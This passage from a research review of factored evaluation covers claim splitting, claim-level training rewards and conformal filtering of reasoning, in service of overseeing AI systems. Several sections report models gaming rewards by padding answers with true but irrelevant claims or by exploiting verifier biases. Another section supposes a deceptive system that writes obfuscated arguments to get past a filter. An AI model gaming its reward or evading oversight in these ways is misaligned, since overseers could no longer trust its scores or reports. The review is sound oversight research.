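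*Think Right, Not More* (Chungkham, V and colleagues, 2025) tested splitting on about 2,500 real-world statements involving quantities or dates, where a checker can look up each figure separately. Llama 3.1 8B reasoned about each statement ten times, and the final verdict came from either a majority vote or a trained model that chose the best attempt. Breaking the statements into yes-or-no questions made almost no difference to the majority vote, and it lowered the F1 score from 53.2 to 51.8 when the trained model chose.

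Chungkham and colleagues attribute the loss to questions about side issues, which drew the model away from the statement's main point. Splitting did the most harm on statements with conflicting evidence, where the model had to weigh several findings against each other. The F1 score for these statements fell from 40.3 to 35.2, while the score for false statements rose by about a point. The researchers also suggest that ten separate attempts already cover many aspects of a statement, so splitting has less to add.

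### Fitting the claims to the verifier

Developers could train a program to stop splitting at the right point. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, found that different verifiers are most confident about claims of different sizes. With retrieved evidence, Llama 3 8B was most confident about claims containing one fact, while a smaller model trained for fact-checking was most confident about claims containing four.

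Lu and colleagues trained a program to keep splitting a text for as long as this made the verifier more confident. On text from PerplexityAI, accuracy rose along with confidence, but on text from ChatGPT, accuracy often didn't improve even though confidence rose. In one test with passages containing four facts each, the trained program made the verifier more confident than FActScore's method did, but accuracy was 65%, compared with 84% for FActScore's. Lu and colleagues blame the verifier's limited ability. An overseer without correct answers to compare with would see confidence rise but couldn't tell whether accuracy had risen too.

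Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, rewarded a splitting program for correct final verdicts and well-written claims. The program produced about eight claims per text and reached an average F1 score of 71.8, while FActScore's method produced about 23 and reached 65.5, so some ways of splitting are much better than others. But the study didn't test the same verifier on whole texts, so it can't show whether the best way of splitting beats not splitting.

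The study does show a risk in splitting texts very little. Lu and colleagues' program produced fewer than two claims per text here, and its verifier accepted 94% of supported Bing Chat answers but caught only 8% of unsupported ones. Magomere and colleagues' program caught 50% of the unsupported answers, but it used a different verifier and accepted only 61% of the supported ones.

### Tests with newer models

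Most of these verifiers are small or several years old. Newer models are better at reading a long passage and finding the one part that the evidence doesn't support, and seem to gain less from splitting. *AtomCite* (2026) tested models from the Gemini, Claude and GPT families on whether the cited pages of a document support a claim. Splitting the claims into smaller facts, all of which had to pass, lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points. The loss was statistically significant for Gemini and Claude but not for GPT. *AtomCite* attributes the loss to mistakes on single facts adding up, so its program checks each claim whole. The program can still split claims for detailed audits, where the user wants to know which part failed.

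These were single claims, not long reports, so the result agrees with Hu and colleagues' finding that splitting short texts further doesn't help. Structured checking may still help with harder material. *Theoria* (2026) compared the two approaches on 185 reasoning problems. A recent model judging whole answers approved 148, of which 14 were wrong, and a structured checker approved 105, of which nine were wrong. The structured checker let fewer errors through mainly because it approved fewer answers.

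Checking the claims in an answer doesn't reveal what the answer leaves out, however good the model is. One prompt in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) has the model break an answer into claims and compare each with a reference answer or other context. The other has it judge the answer whole, with completeness among the criteria, and list any missing points. A program could instead split the reference answer and look for each of its points in the answer being tested. That would show the overseer what was missing, but only if someone already had a good reference answer.

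Newer models may also be better at splitting. *FineVerify* (2026) used GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash to break complicated search questions into separate requirements, and checked candidate answers against each requirement. Human reviewers found 59 of 60 splits fully faithful to the original question and agreed with about 96% of the verdicts on single requirements. But GPT-5-mini made about 12 of these verdicts per candidate, so if its mistakes were independent, about a third of the candidates would have at least one wrong verdict.

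### Whether help for weak verifiers is enough

Defenders of factored evaluation could accept nearly all of these results. The method is meant for overseers who can't judge the whole, so it doesn't matter much if it fails to help verifiers that can. Whether a verifier is too weak to judge a text whole also depends on the text. In Hu and colleagues' experiment with Bing Chat sentences, splitting went from harmful to helpful as the material got longer. A better verifier should be able to handle longer texts whole, but AI systems will also produce longer and harder texts, and splitting may remain useful for those the verifier can't quite judge whole.

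This is a reasonable argument, but there is little evidence for it. The clearest gains are ChatGPT's ten points on HaluEval and the improvement on nine-sentence texts. Other weak verifiers gained little or got worse. The weakness in these experiments also differs from that of a human overseer. AlignScore is bad at comparing a sentence with a passage, and a shorter sentence makes that easier. A human overseer can usually make such comparisons, but may lack the time or expertise to assess a whole piece of research. Ought's judges were in that position, and they did not clearly benefit from splitting.

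In several of these studies, the weak verifier also had help from a more capable model or person. GPT-4o-mini wrote the claims for AlignScore, and doctoral students matched the evidence for Qwen3-14B. If the most capable helper available is the AI being supervised, the overseer would be relying on it to describe its own work fairly. The World Bank example shows how a false text can pass when the splitter changes its meaning, even when nobody is trying to deceive the verifier.

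An overseer could have another model split the text, or compare the claims with the original. That comparison takes time, but it may require much less expertise than checking whether the claims are true. A reader who knows nothing about French diplomacy can notice that the list of claims about the visas leaves out the reason. Finding out whether Khan's criticism was the reason is much harder, and splitting the sentence doesn't make it easier.

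## Training language models on claim-level scores

To train a model on claim-level scores, developers have it write several answers to a question, score the answers with a program, and train the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. After many rounds, the model writes answers that score well, whether or not they are good. The share of true claims is useful for ranking ordinary biographies, because those with the largest share are probably better. But a model can also raise this share by leaving out everything difficult, which few human biographers would do. Factored evaluation can supervise AI systems through training only if its scores stay accurate when models are trained to raise them.

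### Learning from ranked biographies

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of training on claim-level scores. A Llama model with seven billion parameters wrote ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people. The researchers scored each biography with FActScore, the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports. They then trained the model to be more likely to write the higher-scoring biography in every pair about the same person. The method required no human labels.

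The trained version of Llama 2 averaged 17.1 correct claims and 2.0 incorrect ones in biographies of 59 other people. A version trained on the same kind of text without the rankings averaged 12.2 and 5.2. Tian and colleagues also paid people to check the output of Llama 1. In these checks, accuracy rose from 58% to 85%, about as much as the FActScore, so the model had not simply learned to exploit the verifier's errors. Training also changed the writing in ways the score doesn't measure. For example, some biographies no longer told events in their natural order.

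The model had little chance to exploit the score, however, because the researchers collected all the biographies before this training began, so it couldn't try a new kind of answer and see how it scored. *FLAME* (2024) ranked biographies in the same way in one experiment. Its main method covered many kinds of instructions. It ranked answers to factual instructions by their share of supported claims and also used a reward for following instructions. The researchers reported that accuracy improved with no loss of helpfulness. When *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* repeated the training, accuracy improved again, but a language model acting as judge preferred the answers to those of a conventionally trained model only 38% of the time, compared with 51% in the original. The repeat used substitute reward models and a newer judge, which may explain part of the gap.

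### Precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, scored new answers throughout training, so the model could discover what paid. They first had to cut the time needed to check an answer with VeriScore from two minutes to under five seconds. If an answer makes *T* claims and the evidence supports *F* of them, its reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \times (1 \text{ if a judge prefers the answer, otherwise } 0)$$

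The first term is precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. Precision alone favours short answers, because one safe fact scores as well as 50 correct ones and is much easier to produce.

The second term therefore rewards the number of supported claims. The logarithm makes each extra claim worth less than the one before. But a model can increase this number with true claims on any subject. In an early experiment, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" replied that Wildes was an immigration attorney and that it had few details, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

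The third term is meant to stop this. A language model compares the answer with one from the original, untrained model and pays a bonus if the new answer is better overall. (Answers in the wrong format get −1 whatever they say.)

Suppose someone asks who Edda Torvik was. A short answer makes only two claims, both true: that she was Norwegian and that she was a botanist. A full answer gives the eight-claim biography with the wrong date for her moss survey. A padded answer repeats the short one and adds 20 true claims about mosses. Suppose also that the judge gives the bonus only to the full answer. The table uses the main experiment's weights, λ = 0 and μ = 0.1.

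| Answer | Supported claims | Precision alone | Reward with the relevance bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 2 of 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Full | 7 of 8 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Padded | 22 of 22 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Precision alone ranks the full answer last, although it contains far more information about Torvik than either of the others. Adding the bonus moves it above the short answer but not the padded one. The bonus would have to be about 0.18 to rank the full answer first, and the reward would then depend more on a general impression of the whole answer, which claim checking was supposed to replace.

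Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with several versions of the reward. The results below are averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
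| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

An overseer who saw only the claim scores would choose the reward for precision and detail, which led to the highest precision and the second-highest number of supported claims. But the model trained with that reward had the lowest win rate, because it had added true general statements that had little to do with the question. The claim scores also differed little between this kind of training and training on ranked pairs. Training on ranked pairs gave 67.8% precision, nearly the same as the main model, but a win rate of only 37.8%.

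In this experiment, training on precision alone didn't cause the shortening that the detail term was meant to prevent. The number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0, and the main model was trained with no weight on detail. The extra 1 in the denominator may have helped. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* points out that it makes longer answers score slightly higher than shorter ones of the same precision. If every claim is supported, an answer with one claim scores 1/2 and an answer with 30 scores 30/31.

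The same paper found that the reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims in a biography. The relevance bonus contributed only about 0.03 to an average reward near 0.3. The untrained model wrote such claims too, so the retraining didn't cause them, but the reward did little to discourage them. The retraining improved precision by only one to three points, but it used about a tenth of the original amount of training, so this result is weak evidence on whether the published gain is real. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used only automatic judges, not people, to measure that gain.

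Models also pad their output when the units are smaller or the subject is different. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes rewarding a model for each sentence of its reasoning that was faithful to a given text. The model learned to write correct sentences that added no information, so the researchers added a penalty for such sentences. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), on a medical model, warns that models can exploit a simple penalty on the share of false claims. Its reward counts claims that mean the same thing only once, so a model can't dilute a false claim by repeating a true one. It also gives more weight to claims central to the answer.

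### One verdict on the whole answer

Another way to remove the incentive to add easy claims is to use a reward that doesn't count claims. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) retrieved passages related to an answer and had a language model check the whole answer against them for contradictions. The reward was 1 if the model found none and 0 if it found any.

They preferred this reward to a sum over claims for several reasons. A model can't earn partial credit by surrounding an error with true statements. The reward also doesn't depend on how a program splits the text, and a claim isn't penalised because the search failed to find support for it. An admission of ignorance earns 1, so a model loses no reward by declining to guess. Checking the answer in one pass also let the system process two to four times as many answers in the same time.

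The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B. AlpacaEval is a test in which a language model compares the quality of general chatbot answers.

| Training reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong answers to short questions | AlpacaEval score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Share of supported claims | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Whole-answer verdict | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

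The whole-answer reward was better on every measure. In biographies, it cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, mostly by removing false ones, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

This is surprising, because a whole-answer verdict seems to invite short answers even more than precision does. It would give the short and padded answers about Torvik 1 and the full biography 0. A separate penalty for moving too far from the original model's way of answering discouraged the model from shortening its answers. When the researchers made this penalty too weak, the model wrote brief, uninformative answers. They also stopped training if a version lost more than 10% on any test of general ability. The penalty and the stopping rule protected usefulness, which the verdict itself did not reward.

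The comparison also doesn't show that splitting caused the claim reward's poor AlpacaEval score. That reward had no relevance term, which Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had already found to be necessary. The two rewards also differed in whether they were based on support or contradictions, and in whether they gave partial credit. Chen, Asai and colleagues tried some intermediate versions. Rating the whole answer from 0 to 10 let the model exploit the verifier's stylistic biases. Giving a reward of 1 to any answer with a claim score above 0.5 also reduced quality, but an answer can pass that threshold with nearly half its claims unsupported. They didn't report a version that split the answer and required every claim to pass, which would have been the natural test of splitting.

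*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested a claim reward that included the terms missing from the earlier one. It compared four models trained with this reward, which covered precision, detail and relevance, with the same models trained on the whole-answer verdict. On a score that combines precision with the number of supported claims, the two rewards came within 0.7 points of each other for every model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the claim reward raised the score from 61.5 to 68.0 and the whole-answer reward raised it to 68.1. For Qwen3-4B, both rewards slightly lowered the score. These results suggest that much of the earlier gap came from the missing terms, but the score doesn't measure relevance, so it could miss the kind of damage that AlpacaEval detected.

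Luo and colleagues got better results by using claim scores before the answer was written. They scored each step of a model's reasoning, labelled the steps reliable or unreliable, and trained the model to produce these labels itself and base its answer on the reliable steps. With this training, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71.8. Using claim scores to help a model decide which of its reasoning steps to trust is a more limited use than defining a good answer with them.

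### Rewarding what an answer should contain

Claim scores don't penalise omissions, which is a problem when answers need to be complete. Removing partial credit can make the problem worse. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) rewarded models only when every factual sentence in an answer had support. They also had language models list the key points each answer should include, and scored how many the answers covered on a scale from 0 to 1.

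With the all-or-nothing reward, the share of Qwen3-4B's answers that were fully supported rose from 21% to 41%, but the key-point score fell from 0.46 to 0.33. For a second model, with eight billion parameters, the share rose from 21% to 51% and the score fell from 0.36 to 0.16. The second model made fewer than half as many claims as before, and in early runs its answers shrank so quickly that the researchers added a penalty for very short ones. These results may differ from Chen, Asai and colleagues' partly because the verifier rejected sentences that lacked support as well as those that the evidence contradicted.

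Rewarding key points alone caused the opposite problem. Qwen3-4B's key-point score rose to 0.55, but only 10% of its answers were fully supported. Wang and colleagues then gave half the reward for full support, 40% for key points and 10% for a judge's preference. With this mix, 27% of answers were fully supported and the key-point score was 0.50, both better than the untrained model. The mix also improved creative writing, which the all-or-nothing reward had made worse. However, it can still favour a short answer. If the key points for Torvik are the eight facts in the encyclopedia, the short answer scores 0.58 and the full one 0.38, because the full answer loses the half of the reward given for full support over one wrong date.

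A softer combination appears in Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, on a customer-support system at T-Tech. They split human operators' past replies into claims and checked these against the records available to the AI system. About a quarter lacked full support there, often because the operator had seen customer records that the system couldn't. The remaining claims served as a list of what a good reply should contain. The researchers compared several rewards:

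| Reward | Replies with hallucinations | Responses that met the customer's need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision only | 24.8% | 61.8% |
| Including the operator's verified claims only | 76.7% | 86.8% |
| Both, using verified claims | 32.5% | 68.3% |
| Both, using all the operator's claims | 39.1% | 72.6% |

Each reward improved what it paid for at the expense of something else. The final version multiplied precision *p* by a factor that depends on *c*, the share of the operator's verified claims that the reply included:

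$$p \times (0.3 + 0.7c)$$

With the encyclopedia's eight facts about Torvik as the list, this method gives the full answer 0.80 and the other two 0.48 each. The padding doesn't raise the score because mosses aren't on the list, and the wrong date lowers the full answer's score without reducing it to zero. The deployed system's reward also included a bonus for consulting the right documents and penalties for mistakes that professional reviewers had found in its replies.

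These reviewers provide the best evidence here that training with a claim-based reward can reduce unsupported claims outside the training program. They reviewed 800 live conversations for each of two systems and found unsupported claims in 0.6% of answers from the system trained with that reward, compared with 5.0% of answers from a version trained to imitate a stronger model. In a separate live test, the share of conversations closed without a human operator rose from 63.3% with the company's older bot to 80.8%. That test compared two complete systems, so it doesn't show how much the reward contributed.

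The live tests also contradicted a score that had looked reliable. One version earned extra reward for resembling operators' standard replies, and a judge that the researchers had calibrated against human opinions preferred it in 74% of comparisons that weren't ties. With real customers, it closed 78.6% of conversations without an operator, compared with 84.4% for the version that didn't get the extra reward.

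All these methods need someone to decide what a good answer contains. At T-Tech, human operators had already answered the same kinds of questions. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash to write lists for much smaller models. An overseer has neither option when the system is more capable than any available helper. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a checklist based on verified facts that the original model can already express. This doesn't require a more capable author, but the checklist can't include an important point that the model never raised.

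## Reasoning whose steps depend on earlier steps

If a program deletes the date of Edda Torvik's moss survey from the invented biography, the other claims are as easy to check as before. But deleting a line from a mathematical solution can leave the next line without support. Mathematics is therefore a good place to test how much the success of claim-by-claim checking depends on factual claims being independent. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*. They applied a method that judges claims one at a time to competition mathematics, and compared it with a version that tracks which claims depend on which others.

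### Conformal filtering

They started from conformal filtering, which Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) introduced in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*. The user chooses a rate, such as 90%, and the method removes risky claims from each answer so that about that share of filtered answers should contain no false claim.

The program splits an answer into claims and gives each one a confidence score. In the version that Rubin-Toles and colleagues used, GPT-4 writes five other answers to the same question, and a claim scores higher if more of them contain it. To find out how high a score needs to be, people label the claims in a sample of answers as true or false. For each of these answers, the program finds the lowest cut-off at which all the surviving claims are true. With 50 labelled answers and a target of 90%, it then picks the lowest cut-off that works for 46 of them. (Ninety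 per cent of 50 is 45, and the extra one allows for the small sample.)

Let α be the error rate the user will accept and *n* the number of labelled answers. If a new question comes from the same source as the labelled ones, then

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{every remaining claim is correct}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

With 50 labelled answers and a target of 90%, the true rate is between 90% and about 92%. The upper limit depends on some technical conditions. The lower limit holds however bad the confidence scores are, because bad scores only make the program delete more claims, and an answer with no claims left counts as correct.

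Conformal filtering is a clever way around the main problem with the weakest-link rule, which is that an unreliable verifier rejects nearly every long text. It is just as strict, but it deletes the doubtful claims and keeps the rest of the text. Mohri and Hashimoto used it to raise the share of GPT-4's outputs with no false claims from 30% to 80% for biographies and from 75% to 95% for solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset, while keeping most of the claims.

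The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so it doesn't cover any particular answer. It also requires people who can label the sample correctly. An overseer who can't judge the hardest work could label easier work instead, but then the new questions would no longer come from the same source as the labelled ones. The same problem arises if developers keep training the system after people have labelled its answers.

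### Independent and coherent factuality

Mohri and Hashimoto counted an answer as correct if the established facts support each of its claims, taken alone. Rubin-Toles and colleagues call this standard independent factuality. They think it suits tasks that only require recalling facts, such as writing biographies, but not reasoning. For reasoning they propose coherent factuality. Let *X* be the question, *C* the established facts, and *y*₁ to *y*ₙ the claims in the order in which they appear. The answer is coherently factual if

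$$\text{for every } i,\quad y_i \text{ is deducible from } (y_1,\ldots,y_{i-1}),\ X \text{ and } C$$

The paper's main example is the problem of finding *p* + *q* when a straight line passes through the points (2, −5), (*p*, −14), (*p* + 2, −17) and (13, *q*). The model's solution has eight steps and goes wrong at the seventh, where it does not subtract 5. The correct value of *q* is −21.5, so the answer should be −13.5. The table shows what each kind of filtering did with a target of 90%.

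| Step | Claim | Rests on | True? | Independent filtering | Coherent filtering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The slope is −3/2. | the question | yes | kept | kept |
| 2 | The slope is also −9/(*p* − 2). | the question | yes | deleted | kept |
| 3 | Setting these equal gives −3/2 = −9/(*p* − 2). | 1, 2 | yes | kept | kept |
| 4 | So *p* = 8. | 3 | yes | deleted | deleted |
| 5 | The slope is also (*q* + 5)/11. | the question | yes | kept | kept |
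| 6 | Setting this equal to −3/2 gives −3/2 = (*q* + 5)/11. | 1, 5 | yes | kept | kept |
| 7 | So *q* = −16.5. | 6 | no | deleted | deleted |
| 8 | So *p* + *q* = −8.5. | 4, 7 | no | deleted | deleted |

Both filtered answers are independently factual, because every remaining claim is true. But independent filtering deletes step 2, so step 3 sets "these" equal when only one of the two expressions remains. Coherent filtering also deletes a true claim, step 4, but no remaining step depends on it.

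The "rests on" column contains the same information as a deducibility graph, which has a point for each claim and an arrow from each claim to the ones that rest on it. An ideal graph would also have one point for the question and the established facts. Every properly supported claim would connect back to that point, so the program could delete any claim that didn't. Nobody has such a graph, because drawing it requires knowing which claims are right. Rubin-Toles and colleagues use an approximate graph, which shows what each claim relies on but not whether the claim is true.

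### Filtering with a graph

Their method has five steps.

1. GPT-4 answers the question and splits its answer into claims.
2. GPT-4o, a later model, lists the earlier claims that each claim relies on. The instructions tell it to record this even when the reasoning is mistaken.
3. The program gives each claim a risk score based on how rarely it appears in five alternative answers. The best version averages this score with the median score of the claims that rest on it, so a step gains credit if it leads to results that the model reaches repeatedly.
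4. For each possible cut-off, the program deletes the claims that are too risky, and then any claim that has lost something it relies on. This produces a series of partial answers, from an empty one to the complete one.
5. The program uses labelled answers to choose the cut-off, as in ordinary conformal filtering, except that the partial answers must now be coherently factual.

People can provide the labels for the last step in two ways. They can judge whether each partial answer holds together as a whole, which takes a lot of work because one solution has many partial answers. Or they can judge separately whether each claim would be true if the claims it relies on were true. The second way requires only one judgement per claim, and it's a form of factored evaluation because each judgement concerns one claim and its stated premises.

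### Results on competition mathematics

When Rubin-Toles and colleagues set the cut-offs using the separate judgements and tested them against people's judgements of whole partial answers, the method reached its target rates. It produced coherently factual answers 90% of the time while keeping close to 80% of the claims, and 85% of the time while keeping nearly 90%. This is the most useful result for factored evaluation because judging each step along with its premises was enough to predict how people would judge the whole, even though the steps depended heavily on each other.

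Independent filtering missed its targets under the coherent standard, although it met the independent standard that Mohri and Hashimoto designed it for. Both methods used the same GPT-4 answers, so the difference comes from how they treated dependencies between steps.

Cruder ways of handling dependence worked less well. One assumed that each step relies on all the steps before it, so deleting one step meant deleting every later step, and for most targets on MATH it kept fewer claims. Another filtered steps independently and then deleted those left unsupported. This gave coherent answers, but it overshot the target and so deleted more than the user had asked for.

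The researchers also had models grade the filtered answers. They included only cases where the two methods gave different results and where either both answers contained a false claim or neither did. GPT-4o misjudged 37% of the independently filtered answers and 19% of the coherent ones. Most of its mistakes were objections to answers whose claims were all true. Some of these objections may have been reasonable reactions to a missing step, but an overseer would still have to work out whether a step was missing or wrong.

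In another test, GPT-4 received the question and a filtered answer, which it had to complete. When it had no filtered answer to start from, 28% of its solutions contained an error.

| Error rate allowed in filtering | Errors after completing coherent answers | Errors after completing independently filtered answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 10.0% | 26.0% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 16.6% |
| 15% | 14.0% | 18.8% |

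The gap is largest at the strictest setting, where independent filtering barely helped. The researchers suggest that coherent fragments are easier to build on. That seems plausible, but the jump from 16.6% to 26% in the last column is odd enough that some of it may be due to chance.

In a later study, *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that filtering can make final answers worse. They tested coherent filtering with three small models that could then revise their answers. With Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics, it corrected 12% of the wrong answers and spoiled 70% of the right ones. For all three models, on both sets of problems, the share of right answers it spoiled was larger than the share of wrong answers it corrected. Their own method, which tracks the risk as the model writes and stops the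 model when the total gets too high, corrected 43% and spoiled 16% in the same comparison. These figures are tentative, because the reference answers came from having a model think again and some of the comparisons used only 50 questions. Still, they suggest that a small model may not be able to repair a solution with missing steps, even if GPT-4 can.

### Why the graphs made no sense for biographies

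Rubin-Toles and colleagues also tried to make graphs for the biographies in Min and colleagues' FActScore data, but the graphs were nonsensical and contained cycles, in which claims depend on one another. They attribute this to the lack of inherent, directed structure in such texts.

The invented biography shows how a cycle could arise. Someone who grew up in Bergen is probably Norwegian, and a Norwegian is much more likely than other people to have grown up in Bergen. Each claim makes the other more probable, so a model looking for connections might draw arrows in both directions. But neither claim is a step in an argument for the other, and a checker with an encyclopedia can look up either one first. Most claims in real biographies don't depend on others, but a few do. For example, a claim about a twin sister's profession depends on whether the sister exists.

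The paper reports this finding in one sentence and doesn't give the number of graphs that failed. The instructions may have been part of the problem. GPT-4o's published instructions for mathematics state that a claim is likely to be connected to at least one other. If the researchers used the same wording for biographies, they were encouraging the model to invent links. Better instructions might have produced sensible graphs with hardly any arrows. The conclusion would then be much the same, because such graphs would mean that a biography has very few dependencies to map.

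I think this strongly supports the view that fact-checking is a special case. To filter mathematical reasoning properly, the program needed information about which steps depended on which. People who check biographies can get good results without this information. Years of success with biographies therefore provide almost no evidence about whether anyone can map the dependencies in a research plan, or what happens when the map is wrong.

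The results on MATH are also evidence against the most pessimistic version of that view, that decomposition works only for independent claims. The steps of these solutions depended heavily on earlier ones, but people could still judge each step separately once they knew its premises. Formal proofs had already shown that this is possible when authors list every premise in a computer language. Here the solutions were in ordinary mathematical prose, and a language model identified the premises afterwards. So factored evaluation can still work when steps depend on each other, but it also requires identifying each step's premises accurately.

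### How well models find the premises

*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) provides separate evidence that it is worth finding the earlier steps that a step depends on. In the paper, a step's premises are the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it. A model finds these premises, and a verifier then decides whether the step is consistent with them, without seeing the rest of the solution. The verifier identified errors more accurately this way than when it saw everything up to that step, by 6 to 16 percentage points.

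Hiding irrelevant steps may not explain the whole gain. The ordinary verifier had to choose among all the error types at once, while the new method used separate prompts for miscalculations and faulty logic. It also used a simple program to trace what Mukherjee and colleagues call accumulation errors, which are steps that follow correctly from a false premise, like step 8 of the slope problem. It's useful for an overseer to know that correcting step 7 and redoing the addition is enough to fix step 8.

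The models were fairly good at finding premises. On problems from MATH, GPT-4o found about 90% of them, and Llama 3.1 70B found 97%. About three in ten of the steps that each model named weren't premises, but an unnecessary premise usually does less harm than a missing one. Even so, if a model has an independent 10% chance of missing each premise, it will find all the premises in a solution with ten of them only about 35% of the time.

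Rubin-Toles and colleagues checked their first ten graphs from GPT-4o by hand, and all ten were good enough for the method. They differed from ideal graphs by an average of 1.8 changes. Only four of the first ten graphs from Llama 3.1 70B were good enough, and the ten averaged 10.7 changes. Llama's graphs sometimes contained cycles, even for mathematics. GPT-4o also struggled with longer solutions that contained many claims. This is worrying for oversight, because an overseer most needs to split up the judging when the work is long.

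The effect of an incorrect graph depends on how people label the sample. If they judge whole partial answers, the method still reaches its target, though it may delete more than it needs to. If they judge each claim on the assumption that the graph is right, a missing arrow can cause both the people and the program to miss an unsupported step. Claim-by-claim labels take less effort, which makes the method practical for long work, but an overseer who uses them should also have people read some of the filtered answers in full. On a second set of problems, where the researchers had only claim-by-claim labels, the method slightly missed its targets. They say incorrect graphs may be one cause.

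People can also disagree about what is deducible. If step 2 were missing from the slope solution, a mathematician could fill it in within seconds and might accept step 3 as it stands, but a school pupil might not. Rubin-Toles and colleagues deliberately leave "deducible" undefined, so their guarantee depends on the judgement of whoever did the labelling. This probably matters little for competition problems, which have agreed answers and short solutions. But in a policy argument, experts may disagree precisely about whether one claim follows from another.

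### How much survives the filtering

The share of claims kept, nearly 80%, also depends on the problems and the model. In *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026) ran the same method on GPT-5-mini's solutions to 202 problems from MATH. The solutions averaged 7.3 claims, and 81% of the solutions were entirely correct. To raise this to about 90%, the method had to cut the average solution to 3.3 claims, and a target of 95% left only 1.4.

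Much of this loss came from the scoring. One correct solution with 12 claims used a valid technique that the model seldom used when it answered the same problem again. Several important steps therefore looked risky, and the method deleted the whole solution. Hittesdorf and colleagues trained a program to combine about 30 pieces of information about each claim, including its place in the graph. The program kept nine of the 12 claims in that solution and an average of 6.0 per solution at the 90% setting, though it fell just short of the target. A trained program that ignored the graph kept fewer claims than untrained independent filtering, so training helped only in combination with the graph.

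A deceptive system might be able to exploit the way the program scores steps. For one correct step that appeared in none of the alternative answers, about 80% of the score came from its position in the solution and its connections in the graph, neither of which shows that a step is true. Hittesdorf and colleagues warn that their program may not work on reasoning that is well structured but wrong. Obfuscated arguments fit that description, and a model trained to get its claims past the filter could learn to write them.

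### The extension to scientific text

*Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (Mo, Tan and Zhang, July 2026) extends coherent factuality to scientific reasoning, mostly exam-style questions. Each statement must agree with established science and follow from what came before. The system checks each statement as the model writes it, using a language model's assessment, a comparison with any diagrams or equations, and fixed rules for things like conservation of energy. In one example, the model writes that the normal force does work on an object on a slope. The system rejects this statement and has the model continue from the last one that passed.

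With a target of 90% on physics problems, the system kept 80% of claims, compared with 65% for independent filtering. This matches the pattern in mathematics and suggests that tracking dependencies is useful beyond mathematics. Overall, 91.7% of the output was scientifically valid, up from 76.8% for GPT-4 alone.

However, the paper's comparison of partial versions of its system raises doubts about what the graph contributed. On the physics problems, a version with the scientific checks but no graph got 53.1% of the answers right, with a validity rate of 92.1%, compared with 50.1% and 91.7% for the full system. On MATH, the full system was slightly ahead. The paper also gives two different accuracy figures for mechanics problems, 52.3% in the text and 54.4% in a table. I would treat the paper as weak evidence until someone repeats the work. Its remark that graphs of biographies came out nonsensical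 repeats a sentence from Rubin-Toles and colleagues almost word for word, so it doesn't count as a second observation.

All these problems have short solutions and settled knowledge to check them against. Mo and colleagues could consult physics textbooks much as a fact-checker consults an encyclopedia. The experiments therefore relax the assumption that claims are independent, but not the assumption that good evidence is easy to find.

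### Reasoning that the model really uses

A graph drawn after the solution is written describes that solution, which may not be how the model reached its answer. If a model decides on an answer for some other reason and then writes a plausible argument, checking every step won't reveal that reason. In an earlier experiment at Anthropic, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, 2023) tried to prevent this by having a model break a question into subquestions and answer each one in a separate context, where it could not see the original question.

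One example question asks whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. The model can ask for the size of each band separately and then compare the two numbers. When a later subquestion depends on an earlier answer, the model has to copy that answer into the subquestion. This records the dependencies as the model works, much as in factored cognition, so nobody has to reconstruct them.

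The researchers compared reasoning in separate contexts with ordinary step-by-step reasoning on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. They measured faithfulness, meaning how well the stated reasoning reflects what led to the answer, by altering the question or the reasoning. When they added something to the prompt that might bias the model, such as a user's suggested answer, accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points with ordinary reasoning and 3.6 with separate contexts. When they inserted mistakes into the reasoning, the model changed its final answer much more often with separate contexts (a score of 33.6 against 9.6), which suggests it relied more on what it had written.

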